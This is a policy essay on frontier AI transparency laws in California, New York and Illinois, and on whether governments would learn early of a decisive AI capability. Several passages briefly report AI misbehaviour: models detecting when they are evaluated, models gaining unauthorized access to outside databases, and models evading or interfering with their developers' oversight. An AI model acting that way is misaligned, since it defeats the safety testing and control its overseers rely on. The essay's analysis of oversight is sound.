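# Transparency and whistleblower laws as ways for governments to learn of frontier AI progress

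## What governments need to know about AI progress, and why they might not know it

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish some of what they know about those models and their dangers, or to report it to a public agency. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025, and the European Union has comparable rules. Some of these laws also protect whistleblowers, meaning employees who warn the authorities. Legislators wrote these laws to reduce the risk of disasters, but a government might also learn from the same reports that a company on its territory is close to building an AI system of great military or economic importance.

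### Why a company can be months ahead of the public

AI companies can use their new models before anyone else can. A company first trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers (the model's weights) until it performs well on vast amounts of data. Staff then test the model, train it further and often use it for the company's own tasks, such as writing code or running experiments. This can take months, and the company may then decide not to sell access. Outsiders don't have the test results unless the company shares them. Someone who tries the best product on the market is therefore seeing older technology than the company's engineers are.

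In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withheld a model called Mythos from general release and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* By the time the government reacted, Mythos could reportedly already find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, reports that the Trump administration grew much more concerned about frontier AI after the restricted release, and that the White House briefly explored a government review of such models before they go on sale.

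Governments could follow some earlier technologies more easily because they funded the research and could usually see the results. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that public money drove the discoveries behind nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. In AI, by contrast, the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on nondefense research and development in fiscal year 2025, while private investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Segal concludes that the leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do, and that a dramatic breakthrough may find governments unprepared.

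*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes the same problem as an information asymmetry. It compares AI companies to energy companies, which had unusual insight into the climate effects of their products and did not fully share it with policymakers, though it explicitly does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. It also cites a 2024 index of major developers' openness, in which the average score was 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigation and 15% for the effects of models once in use.

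The companies' own knowledge is also incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues report evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so a test may understate the harm a model could do after release. A government would face the same uncertainty even if it received every test result.

### Would a government find out in time?

Some forecasters expect governments to take control of AI development once they understand its military stakes. The best-known version of this forecast is in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In part *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US national security state would get involved as the AI race intensified, and that some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people at almost all cognitive tasks) would exist by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned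 that no start-up could handle superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields.

The Cairo Review essay predicts a more gradual process. Officials would first seek visibility through reporting and model evaluations, then a say over which models companies may deploy, then close integration with defense work. Outright nationalization would come only if those steps failed or a crisis struck. One possible trigger it lists for harsher control is "loss of visibility", where regulators learn too late of a major training run or a jump in capability, or cannot evaluate it independently.

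Either way, the government has to find out about the progress. People who discussed these scenarios long assumed that it would do so only through voluntary disclosure, in which a company tells a government about its progress when no law requires it to. But in 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. President Trump rescinded that order, and under his own order of June 2026, companies can choose whether to give the government access to models before release. Early in 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* said the country was relying mainly on "faith in the frontier labs" for the automation of AI research to go well.

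The state and European laws replace some of that trust with legal duties. A decisive capability is AI ability great enough to give its holder a commanding military, economic or political advantage. If a company reached one and preferred to keep it secret, would these laws ensure that a government able to act on it found out soon enough to matter? If not, the company still decides whether the government learns of it. No statute uses the term "decisive capability", so the answer depends on duties that legislators wrote for other purposes.

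### Four things a government could learn

The earliest and least informative sign of AI progress is that a large model is in training. A training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, but its size does not reveal what the finished model will be able to do. None of the three state laws requires a developer to announce that a particular run has begun. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* do require the largest developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people. An agency could therefore learn that a company builds frontier models but not which model it is building now, unless the agency uses its power to ask for more.

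Evidence of what a model can do comes from tests, and the company runs most of them. When Bommasani and colleagues looked for signs of growing danger in the first half of 2025, they drew heavily on system cards and model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google wrote that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the next few months might reach the level of cyberattack assistance that it defines as critical. Both companies gave these warnings before their models had the capabilities, but they were describing their own tests, in documents published with models that were already being released.

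**How fast AI is speeding up AI research.** This may be the most important of the four facts for anyone worried about a decisive lead. If AI systems do more of the research, a company with a modest lead could widen it quickly, and outsiders would see the effect only in later releases. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI does all of the research and each generation of systems builds a better one. Hyperdimensional treats a step-change acceleration of an already fast field as the conservative case. The relevant evidence is inside the companies: how much of the research the models do, how long experiments take, and how much sooner results arrive. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put California's law into practice, lists recursive self-improvement among the challenges the state still has to respond to.

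Governments need to know when something has gone wrong, such as when someone steals a model's weights or a model escapes its developer's control. All three states require reports of certain "critical safety incidents", though a serious OpenAI incident in July 2026 fell outside the definition. An accident can also expose a capability that nobody had announced. Ziosi and colleagues mention models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. An official who read about such an event would learn something about the models' hacking skills as well as their safety. But a company could make a decisive advance without any accident.

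### Laws about catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the model for the other two state laws. Its central concept is catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

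- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not list strategic advantage. A model that could plan a military campaign better than any general staff, or do the work of a whole research department, would not meet the definition unless it also created a material risk of one of the listed incidents. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and losses in the value of company shares, so a model that made the share prices of its owner's competitors collapse would not qualify on that ground. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between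 a developer and a federal body.

The California Legislature did have some early warning in mind. In its findings, it cites a need to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and to alert policymakers to serious risks. It also expects incident reports to help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. But legislators wanted to be warned of danger to the public, and a company can hold a commanding lead while truthfully reporting that this danger is low. Signs of danger and signs of a lead overlap most for cyberattack and weapons skills, which are both hazards and military assets.

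The laws also specify who has to report. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about four months to reach that total. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, companies that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

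Each threshold could miss a company that matters. Bommasani and colleagues note that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen, so a later model might reach the same ability while staying below the computing threshold. Under the revenue test, a well-funded start-up that trained enormous models but kept them for its own research would have little revenue, so it would escape most of the heavier duties unless it had a high-revenue affiliate. The leading developers of 2026 have revenues well above $500 million, so for now this gap concerns newcomers.

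All three statutes rely on the phrase "internal use" without defining it. It ordinarily means a developer running a model for its own work, such as research, before or without releasing it. The statutes do define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when this is mainly for development or evaluation. A company could therefore use its best model for its own research for a year without deploying it, and so without having to publish a report on it. Legislators created a separate, confidential channel to state agencies for this period.

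### From SB 1047 to SB 315

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, was much more demanding. It would have placed obligations on companies that supply computing power as well as on developers, and required a way to shut a model down completely. Industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what the state should do.

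*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. Under its "trust but verify" approach, developers should publish what they know about their technology because they understand it best. Independent evaluators and protected whistleblowers must be able to check what developers publish, because developers have a stake in what it shows. The report also noted that biosecurity rules cover research inside a laboratory whether or not anything leaves it, which is a precedent for examining AI models before release.

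Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. One of its findings repeats a principle of the 2025 study nearly word for word. Bommasani and colleagues had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing as key instruments of transparency, but the legislature's version leaves out third-party evaluations. CSIS records that legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to the bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

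New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 brought the act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

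Illinois restored some of the verification with SB 315, which requires an annual audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out this audit as the law's new element. The bill passed almost unanimously in May 2026, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, under the name "reverse federalism".

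| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Thresholds | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
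| Illinois SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Same | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incidents also to the Attorney General |

In early December 2026, only California's law is in force. Illinois's law takes effect in stages, on dates set out in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the first compulsory audits are still more than a year away. The federal government could also weaken or block all three laws. The Trump administration wants a light federal standard that would override state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court.

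## What developers must publish about their models

California's SB 53, the only one of the three state laws that is in force, requires developers to publish two kinds of document. A frontier AI framework describes how a company assesses and manages catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. A transparency report describes a single model and is published when the developer releases that model. Rival companies and foreign governments can read these documents, so developers have good reason to leave out their most valuable findings.

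### The frontier AI framework

Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework. They must also comply with it, which gives the document most of its legal force, because SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own. The California Legislature listed ten matters and left each company to describe how it approaches them:

- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
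- applying safeguards based on those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
- protecting the weights of unreleased models against theft and tampering;
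- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- governing the company so that staff actually carry out these processes;
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The items on extensive internal use, unreleased weights and internal risk apply to models that no customer has seen, but a company satisfies them by describing its procedures. It doesn't have to disclose whether it currently has such a model or what it found when it last applied those procedures.

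The thresholds could be more useful to an outsider. If a company has defined in writing what it considers a dangerous level of ability, outsiders can better interpret a later announcement that a model has reached it. But the company chooses the level. Neither California nor New York requires any specific test, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. SB 53 also requires thresholds only for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute's list of dangers does not include automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, so a company can decide whether to set a threshold for it.

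Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary document. Where the law requires more than the policy covers, Anthropic uses separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic's version history lists four versions of the policy published between February 24 and May 26, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the February version as the most significant update so far. The earlier policy had defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its changes.

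Companies have ordinary reasons to keep revising their policies in a field that moves this fast. Still, an official using a company's threshold as an alarm would have to keep checking whether the company had changed it. SB 53 requires a company to review its required framework at least once a year. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, so the public may learn of a changed threshold a month late.

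### The report at release

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The basic report gives only the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

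A restricted release counts as deployment, because "deploy" means giving a third party access for purposes other than development or evaluation. Anthropic therefore deployed Mythos when it gave the model to selected companies in April 2026, even though the public could not buy it. Companies do not have to give advance notice, so they can publish the report on the day the model goes on sale.

Under SB 53, a model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report, so a company that delays a release for safety also delays the compulsory report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose to tell the public about such a delay. On November 30, 2026, he wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the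 same essay, he revealed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

### Redactions, false statements and fines

SB 53 lets a developer redact passages that would reveal its trade secrets, weaken its cybersecurity, or endanger the public or national security, as well as anything another law requires it to withhold. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must keep the full text for five years but doesn't have to send it to any agency.

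Each of these grounds is reasonable, and together they readily cover a decisive capability. A training method that doubles the speed of research is a trade secret, and a model's ability to break into military networks is a matter of national security. Companies already redact for such reasons in publications that no law requires. For example, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the nonprofit evaluator METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

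The rule on false statements is broader than the publication duties. It forbids every frontier developer from materially misleading people about the catastrophic risks of its frontier models or how it manages those risks. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. The statute does not limit the ban to the required documents, so the ban would seem to cover interviews and blog posts too. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

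But the ban does not stop a company from staying silent about its best unreleased model, since silence is not a false statement. A company that falsely denied having a large research lead might also escape the ban, because a research lead is not in itself a catastrophic risk.

A large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these fines. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the penalty clause does not mention them. The fines are trivial for the leading companies. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17.0 billion, or about $1 million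 every eight minutes. The bad publicity from a lawsuit may worry a company more, but the fine would not deter a company that thought secrecy was worth billions.

New York will require much the same documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. New York allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the law was amended. Gluck notes that the state's Attorney General can also seek a court order against a developer. The law exempts universities doing academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

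New York's new oversight office has broad power to make rules, including rules that require further reporting or publication. It might use this power to ask for earlier information without a new statute. This could be the most important difference between the state laws, since California's technology department can only recommend changes to its law's main definitions. Illinois, which adds the independent audit, will not require frameworks until 2028.

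### What an official could have read in October 2026

Suppose an official wanted to know, in October 2026, what Anthropic's next model could do and how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The newest release report was Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic assessed the risk from automated AI research as low. It said the model remained "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and that its ability to speed up the company's research was "in line with current trends".

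This might have reassured an official even if the trend was steep. Comparing a model with the trend shows only whether that model is a surprise. Someone worried about a widening lead would want to know how fast the whole series is improving.

The official would also have found some information that SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish. The August risk report includes notes on its coverage of unreleased models and assesses a model identified only as "Model 2". *When AI builds itself* gives internal data on Anthropic's own progress, including the claim that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. These documents came closer to answering the official's question than the system card did.

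Meanwhile, Anthropic already had its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. By September 23, METR staff had tested it remotely and received some information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). They considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Giving METR access to evaluate the model did not count as deployment under SB 53, so Anthropic did not yet owe the public a report.

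Anthropic released the models on November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). By then, they had helped the company's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The public report therefore came at least 47 days after the first date on which the model is known to have been testable, and internal use probably began even earlier.

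Anthropic released Mythos 5.1's successor 69 days after publishing the Mythos 5.1 system card. For 47 of those days, or about two-thirds of the time, the newest public report described a model that Anthropic had already surpassed.

When Anthropic did publish the new system card, it wrote that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met its threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that it planned to publish more on the overall trend soon (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents at length, was unconvinced and headed his section on the subject "We Are Being Gaslit Here" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

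### What Anthropic told investors

The next day, Anthropic disclosed something more important in a document required by securities law rather than AI law. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue if it misstates or omits important facts. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an offering of 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $60 billion, so the company and its lawyers had strong reasons to be careful.

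Zinner compared the three versions of the filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on how fast it was progressing overall and on "what we expect from future models", not on the performance of the models it already had.

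The threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, meaning that capabilities improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate. Research automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Under the policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one. Zinner points out that the filing and the system card therefore don't contradict each other, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. He also sees a practical reason to count expectations, since by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the company has already done the research that caused it.

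None of SB 53's publication duties required this announcement. A framework explains how a company would judge its models, and a transparency report covers the model it is releasing, but Anthropic was describing an expectation about future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic therefore made the clearest public statement about the speed of AI research at a leading developer, arguably the fact a government would most want to know, in its list of risks for potential shareholders.

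Rijo reports that the filings also disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments to buy computing power, which gives some indication of the scale of future training. After reading the October version, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan was recursive self-improvement, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve this.

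Even so, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It made the disclosure because it was about to sell shares, and a company that stayed private could reach the same point and file nothing. A listed company must report regularly to its shareholders, and those reports might disclose some of this information. But they only have to cover what matters to investors, so a company could leave out a fact of great military importance that had little effect on profits.

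### Is transparency enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in November 2025 that SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. It mainly objected that nobody systematically checks what companies publish. The state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and would probably catch only egregious cases.

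The group also objects that the law sets no minimum safety standard. A company could announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and it could drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new policy. A company that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The group wanted any federal law to include independent verification, a way to update the rules, and legal powers to respond in an emergency.

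Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* considers the law's modest requirements a strength. Experts have not yet agreed on standards for dangerous behavior in AI systems, so detailed requirements written now might guard against hypothetical harms and hinder experiments. On this view, disclosure gives legislators the evidence they need to write better rules later.

Reason Foundation warns, however, that companies may meet the requirement with filings from which the state learns nothing, especially if they must file on a schedule when nothing has changed. It also considers the computing threshold weak, because the computing power needed for a given result has often halved about every 16 months. If that rate continued, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only a quarter as many in less than three years.

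The two sides disagree about whether a state should trust what companies publish and what it should require of them. For a government trying to learn of a decisive lead, the content and timing of the documents matter at least as much. Even if an independent auditor had confirmed every sentence of the Mythos 5.1 system card, an official reading it in October would have learned nothing about Mythos 5.2. Reason Foundation's worry about paperwork is also relevant, because more frequent reports on catastrophic risk could still leave out the pace of research, as the present ones do.

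To give earlier warning, a law would need to impose a duty that begins with training or internal use, and companies would need a measure of progress they could report before release. One candidate is "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be at that point. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that companies rarely share such data, but published Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, after OpenAI's chief scientist published his company's in November. Pretraining loss does not cover the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a government that relied on it alone could miss much of the progress.

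## Confidential reports on models used inside the company

SB 53 already imposes one reporting duty that can begin before a model is released. A large frontier developer must regularly send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. If a company spent a year doing research with a model it never sold, these summaries would be the only regular reports it owed the state about that model.

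### From assessment to summary

The company must first describe in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and then do what it described. For example, if the framework calls for an assessment before staff use a new model extensively, staff might test whether the model could carry out a cyberattack without supervision, consider whether the company's safeguards would stop it, and record their judgment of the remaining risk.

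The company then sends Cal OES a summary of that assessment. By default it does this every three months, but it may choose "another reasonable schedule" by telling the agency in writing, and the agency does not have to agree. The statute sets no maximum interval, so if a company decided to report once a year, the Attorney General would have to convince a court that this was unreasonable.

The same sentence of the statute calls for "written updates, as appropriate". This might require a company to write to Cal OES between summaries when something important changes, or only to tell the agency when it changes its schedule. The first reading would make the summaries much more useful as a warning, but the wording fits either.

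The release of Claude Mythos 5.2 illustrates how much the filing schedule matters. The evaluator METR had tested the model by September 23, 2026, and Anthropic released it on November 9. If a company in that position had finished its assessment by the end of September and filed at the end of each calendar quarter, Cal OES would have learned of the model 40 days before the public did. If it had filed at the end of August and November, Cal OES would have learned of the model three weeks after the release. Both schedules are hypothetical, and both meet the three-month default.

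It is also unclear which assessments companies must summarize. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as arising from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, but the summaries have to cover only risk from internal use. A company could argue that it may leave out an assessment of a model still in training, because that concerns development, and an assessment of how easily thieves could copy the model's weights, because that concerns storage.

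Companies submit the summaries through a secure portal, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES's web page on the law. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. Legislators also exempted the summaries from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and rival companies cannot use that law to obtain them. The legislators explained that risk assessments might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

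SB 53 gives Cal OES few duties or powers over the summaries it receives. The agency must review every incident report that a developer submits, but it does not have to review summaries. The law gives it no express power to ask for the full assessment. The clause that lets Cal OES pass incident reports to the federal government does not mention summaries. From January 2027, Cal OES must report to the Legislature each year on incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Neither annual report has to include the number of summaries received.

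### From public assessments to confidential summaries

An earlier draft of the bill would have required large developers to publish online any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a July 16 hearing. Each developer would also have set its own schedule, but would have had to publish it and specify it in days. Developers could have redacted the assessments under rules much like the final law's rules for public documents.

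Legislators changed this on September 5, 2025, to address opponents' concerns. Companies would now send confidential summaries to Cal OES. The committee's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a September 11 hearing, lists this change among more than a dozen that narrowed the bill. The analysts still considered the duty very important because the gravest dangers might appear while a model was still inside the company, and transparency reports cover only released models.

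The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected to quarterly reporting. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's Assembly floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they called it unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. They added that the requirement could "unintentionally make us less safe" unless Cal OES had ironclad safeguards.

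The security worry is reasonable, because if every leading developer wrote candidly about its unreleased models, Cal OES would hold documents that any foreign intelligence service would want. Legislative analysts thought the agency's work under the bill, including receiving summaries and reviewing incidents, might cost in the low millions of dollars a year. A company that doubted whether that amount would pay for adequate protection would have a legitimate reason to put as little as possible in its summaries.

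Confidentiality could also make the summaries more informative, because a company might tell a few officials something it would have redacted from a public document. SB 53's explicit right to redact applies only to documents that developers publish. The law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to published documents, so it seems to cover the summaries too.

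Under the July draft, a reader would have seen the full assessment, with a description of any gaps. A summary leaves things out, and the company does not have to mark what is missing. Outside researchers could have compared different companies' assessments and noticed when one was late. Now only Cal OES can do this. The state gained something by giving up that outside scrutiny only if companies tell Cal OES more than they would have told the public.

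### The incentive to assess less

The duty applies to "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, which may well include assessments that the company's framework does not call for. But a company only has to summarize the assessments it makes. A company that studies its unreleased models carefully will have more to report, some of which may be alarming, while one that studies them less can send shorter and more reassuring summaries. If a model later did harm, an alarming document in a state agency's files could also cause trouble for the company.

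The main protection against this is the developer's own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law but credits it with holding developers legally accountable to their own commitments. If a large frontier developer promised to assess every new model before extensive internal use and then skipped an assessment, it would violate its framework, and the Attorney General could seek a fine. The Attorney General could also seek a fine if the developer failed to send a required summary.

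However, the company decides what to promise. It could commit to one assessment a year, or to assessing only models above a level of ability that it chooses. The July draft was stricter, requiring each developer to explain "in specific detail" its testing procedures for risks from internal use, and to say how, if at all, it excluded some models from its safety protocol. The final law requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" assessing and managing these risks, which leaves room for a vague answer.

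A company that later wanted to cut back would have to publish the change and justify it. Outsiders might therefore notice if a company weakened a clear promise, but they would have more trouble noticing if it had never made one.

Companies also have their own reasons to assess these risks thoroughly. A model used inside a company can damage its systems or leak its secrets, so managers will want to know whether it might. Anthropic told legislators in 2025 that SB 53 would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did. It also warned that, without such a law, competition could give companies growing incentives to scale back their safety and disclosure programs. This is a good argument for a common legal minimum. For internal-use assessments, though, SB 53 lets each company set most of its own minimum, so a company under competitive pressure could still do less than its rivals.

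There is no public evidence that any company has avoided an assessment so that it wouldn't have to report it. Such evidence would be hard to find, because outsiders cannot see the summaries and usually don't know which assessments a company has made.

### What a summary can leave out

SB 53 sets no minimum content for a summary, though it requires incident reports to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Cal OES could have published a template for the summaries, but its page on the law only repeats the statutory sentence. A company could therefore send ten pages on each unreleased model, with test results and a description of the safeguards, or one paragraph saying that it assessed its internal use and found the catastrophic risk to be low. The Attorney General can seek a fine when a company fails to send a "compliant"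 document, but with no required content, it would be hard to show that the single paragraph did not comply.

An official looking for a decisive capability has a further problem, because a company can have a very powerful model and a low risk of catastrophe. Suppose one company has an ordinary model on badly guarded servers, and its staff conclude that criminals could steal it and use it in a serious cyberattack. A second company has a model that can run an entire research program, but it keeps the model on an isolated network, monitors everything it does, and concludes that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Both assessments could be honest and correct. The first company's summary would look more worrying, although the second company has the potentially decisive lead.

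The second company's summary might still reveal what its model can do. A careful assessor usually has to establish that before judging whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company might include this reasoning in the summary. The summary might also discuss automated AI research, since a model that does much of a company's research might have opportunities to interfere with the people and software overseeing it. SB 53's list of dangers includes evading a developer's control, but not the pace of research. But a company could satisfy the text of the law about as well by reporting only its conclusion, and the official would then learn almost nothing.

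The September amendments that made the summaries confidential also changed the definition of catastrophic risk to exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government." Suppose the US military lawfully used a model to disable an enemy's power grid and caused more than $1 billion in damage. The risk of that damage would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so a developer that ran the model for the military could leave that risk out of its summary.

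This exclusion probably matters little to a federal government trying to learn about AI progress, because the officials who commissioned the work would already know about it, although they might not tell other agencies. It matters more to California, because a company could do its most advanced work under federal contracts and the state might not hear about it. The exclusion does not extend to the company's other uses of the same model. If the company also used the model for its own research, and an assessment found a material risk that the model would escape its control and cause a catastrophe, the company would still have to include that assessment in a summary.

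### New York and Illinois

According to Morrison Foerster, the new oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services must set up one channel for reporting critical safety incidents and another for large frontier developers to submit their internal-use summaries. New York defines catastrophic risk as California does, so a summary about a powerful but well-controlled model could be equally reassuring there.

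New York's office may be able to demand more. It could perhaps use its rulemaking authority, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad, to specify what a summary must contain, or to ask for an update when a company starts using a much stronger model. The only regulations SB 53 expressly lets California's Cal OES adopt are ones that recognize federal incident-reporting rules as a substitute for the state's own. New York's department is also a financial regulator, so it has long handled confidential company information. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share such reports securely through an existing financial-regulatory platform.

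In Illinois, the summaries will go to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, which is closer to California's arrangement. The state's framework requirement doesn't begin until 2028. Before then, a company that skipped an internal-use assessment would not be violating an Illinois framework, though it might be violating its Californian one. Once the requirement begins, the independent auditors could give Illinois a way to check whether companies carry out the assessments they promise.

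A company covered by all three laws could probably send all three states the same summary. That would save work, but the three agencies would then have the same limited information. If New York asked for more detail than California does, the company might find it easiest to give every state the longer version.

### Are companies complying?

There appears to be no public record of whether any company has filed an internal-use summary. Cal OES lists the summaries among the reports its portal accepts, but the page doesn't show how many have arrived.

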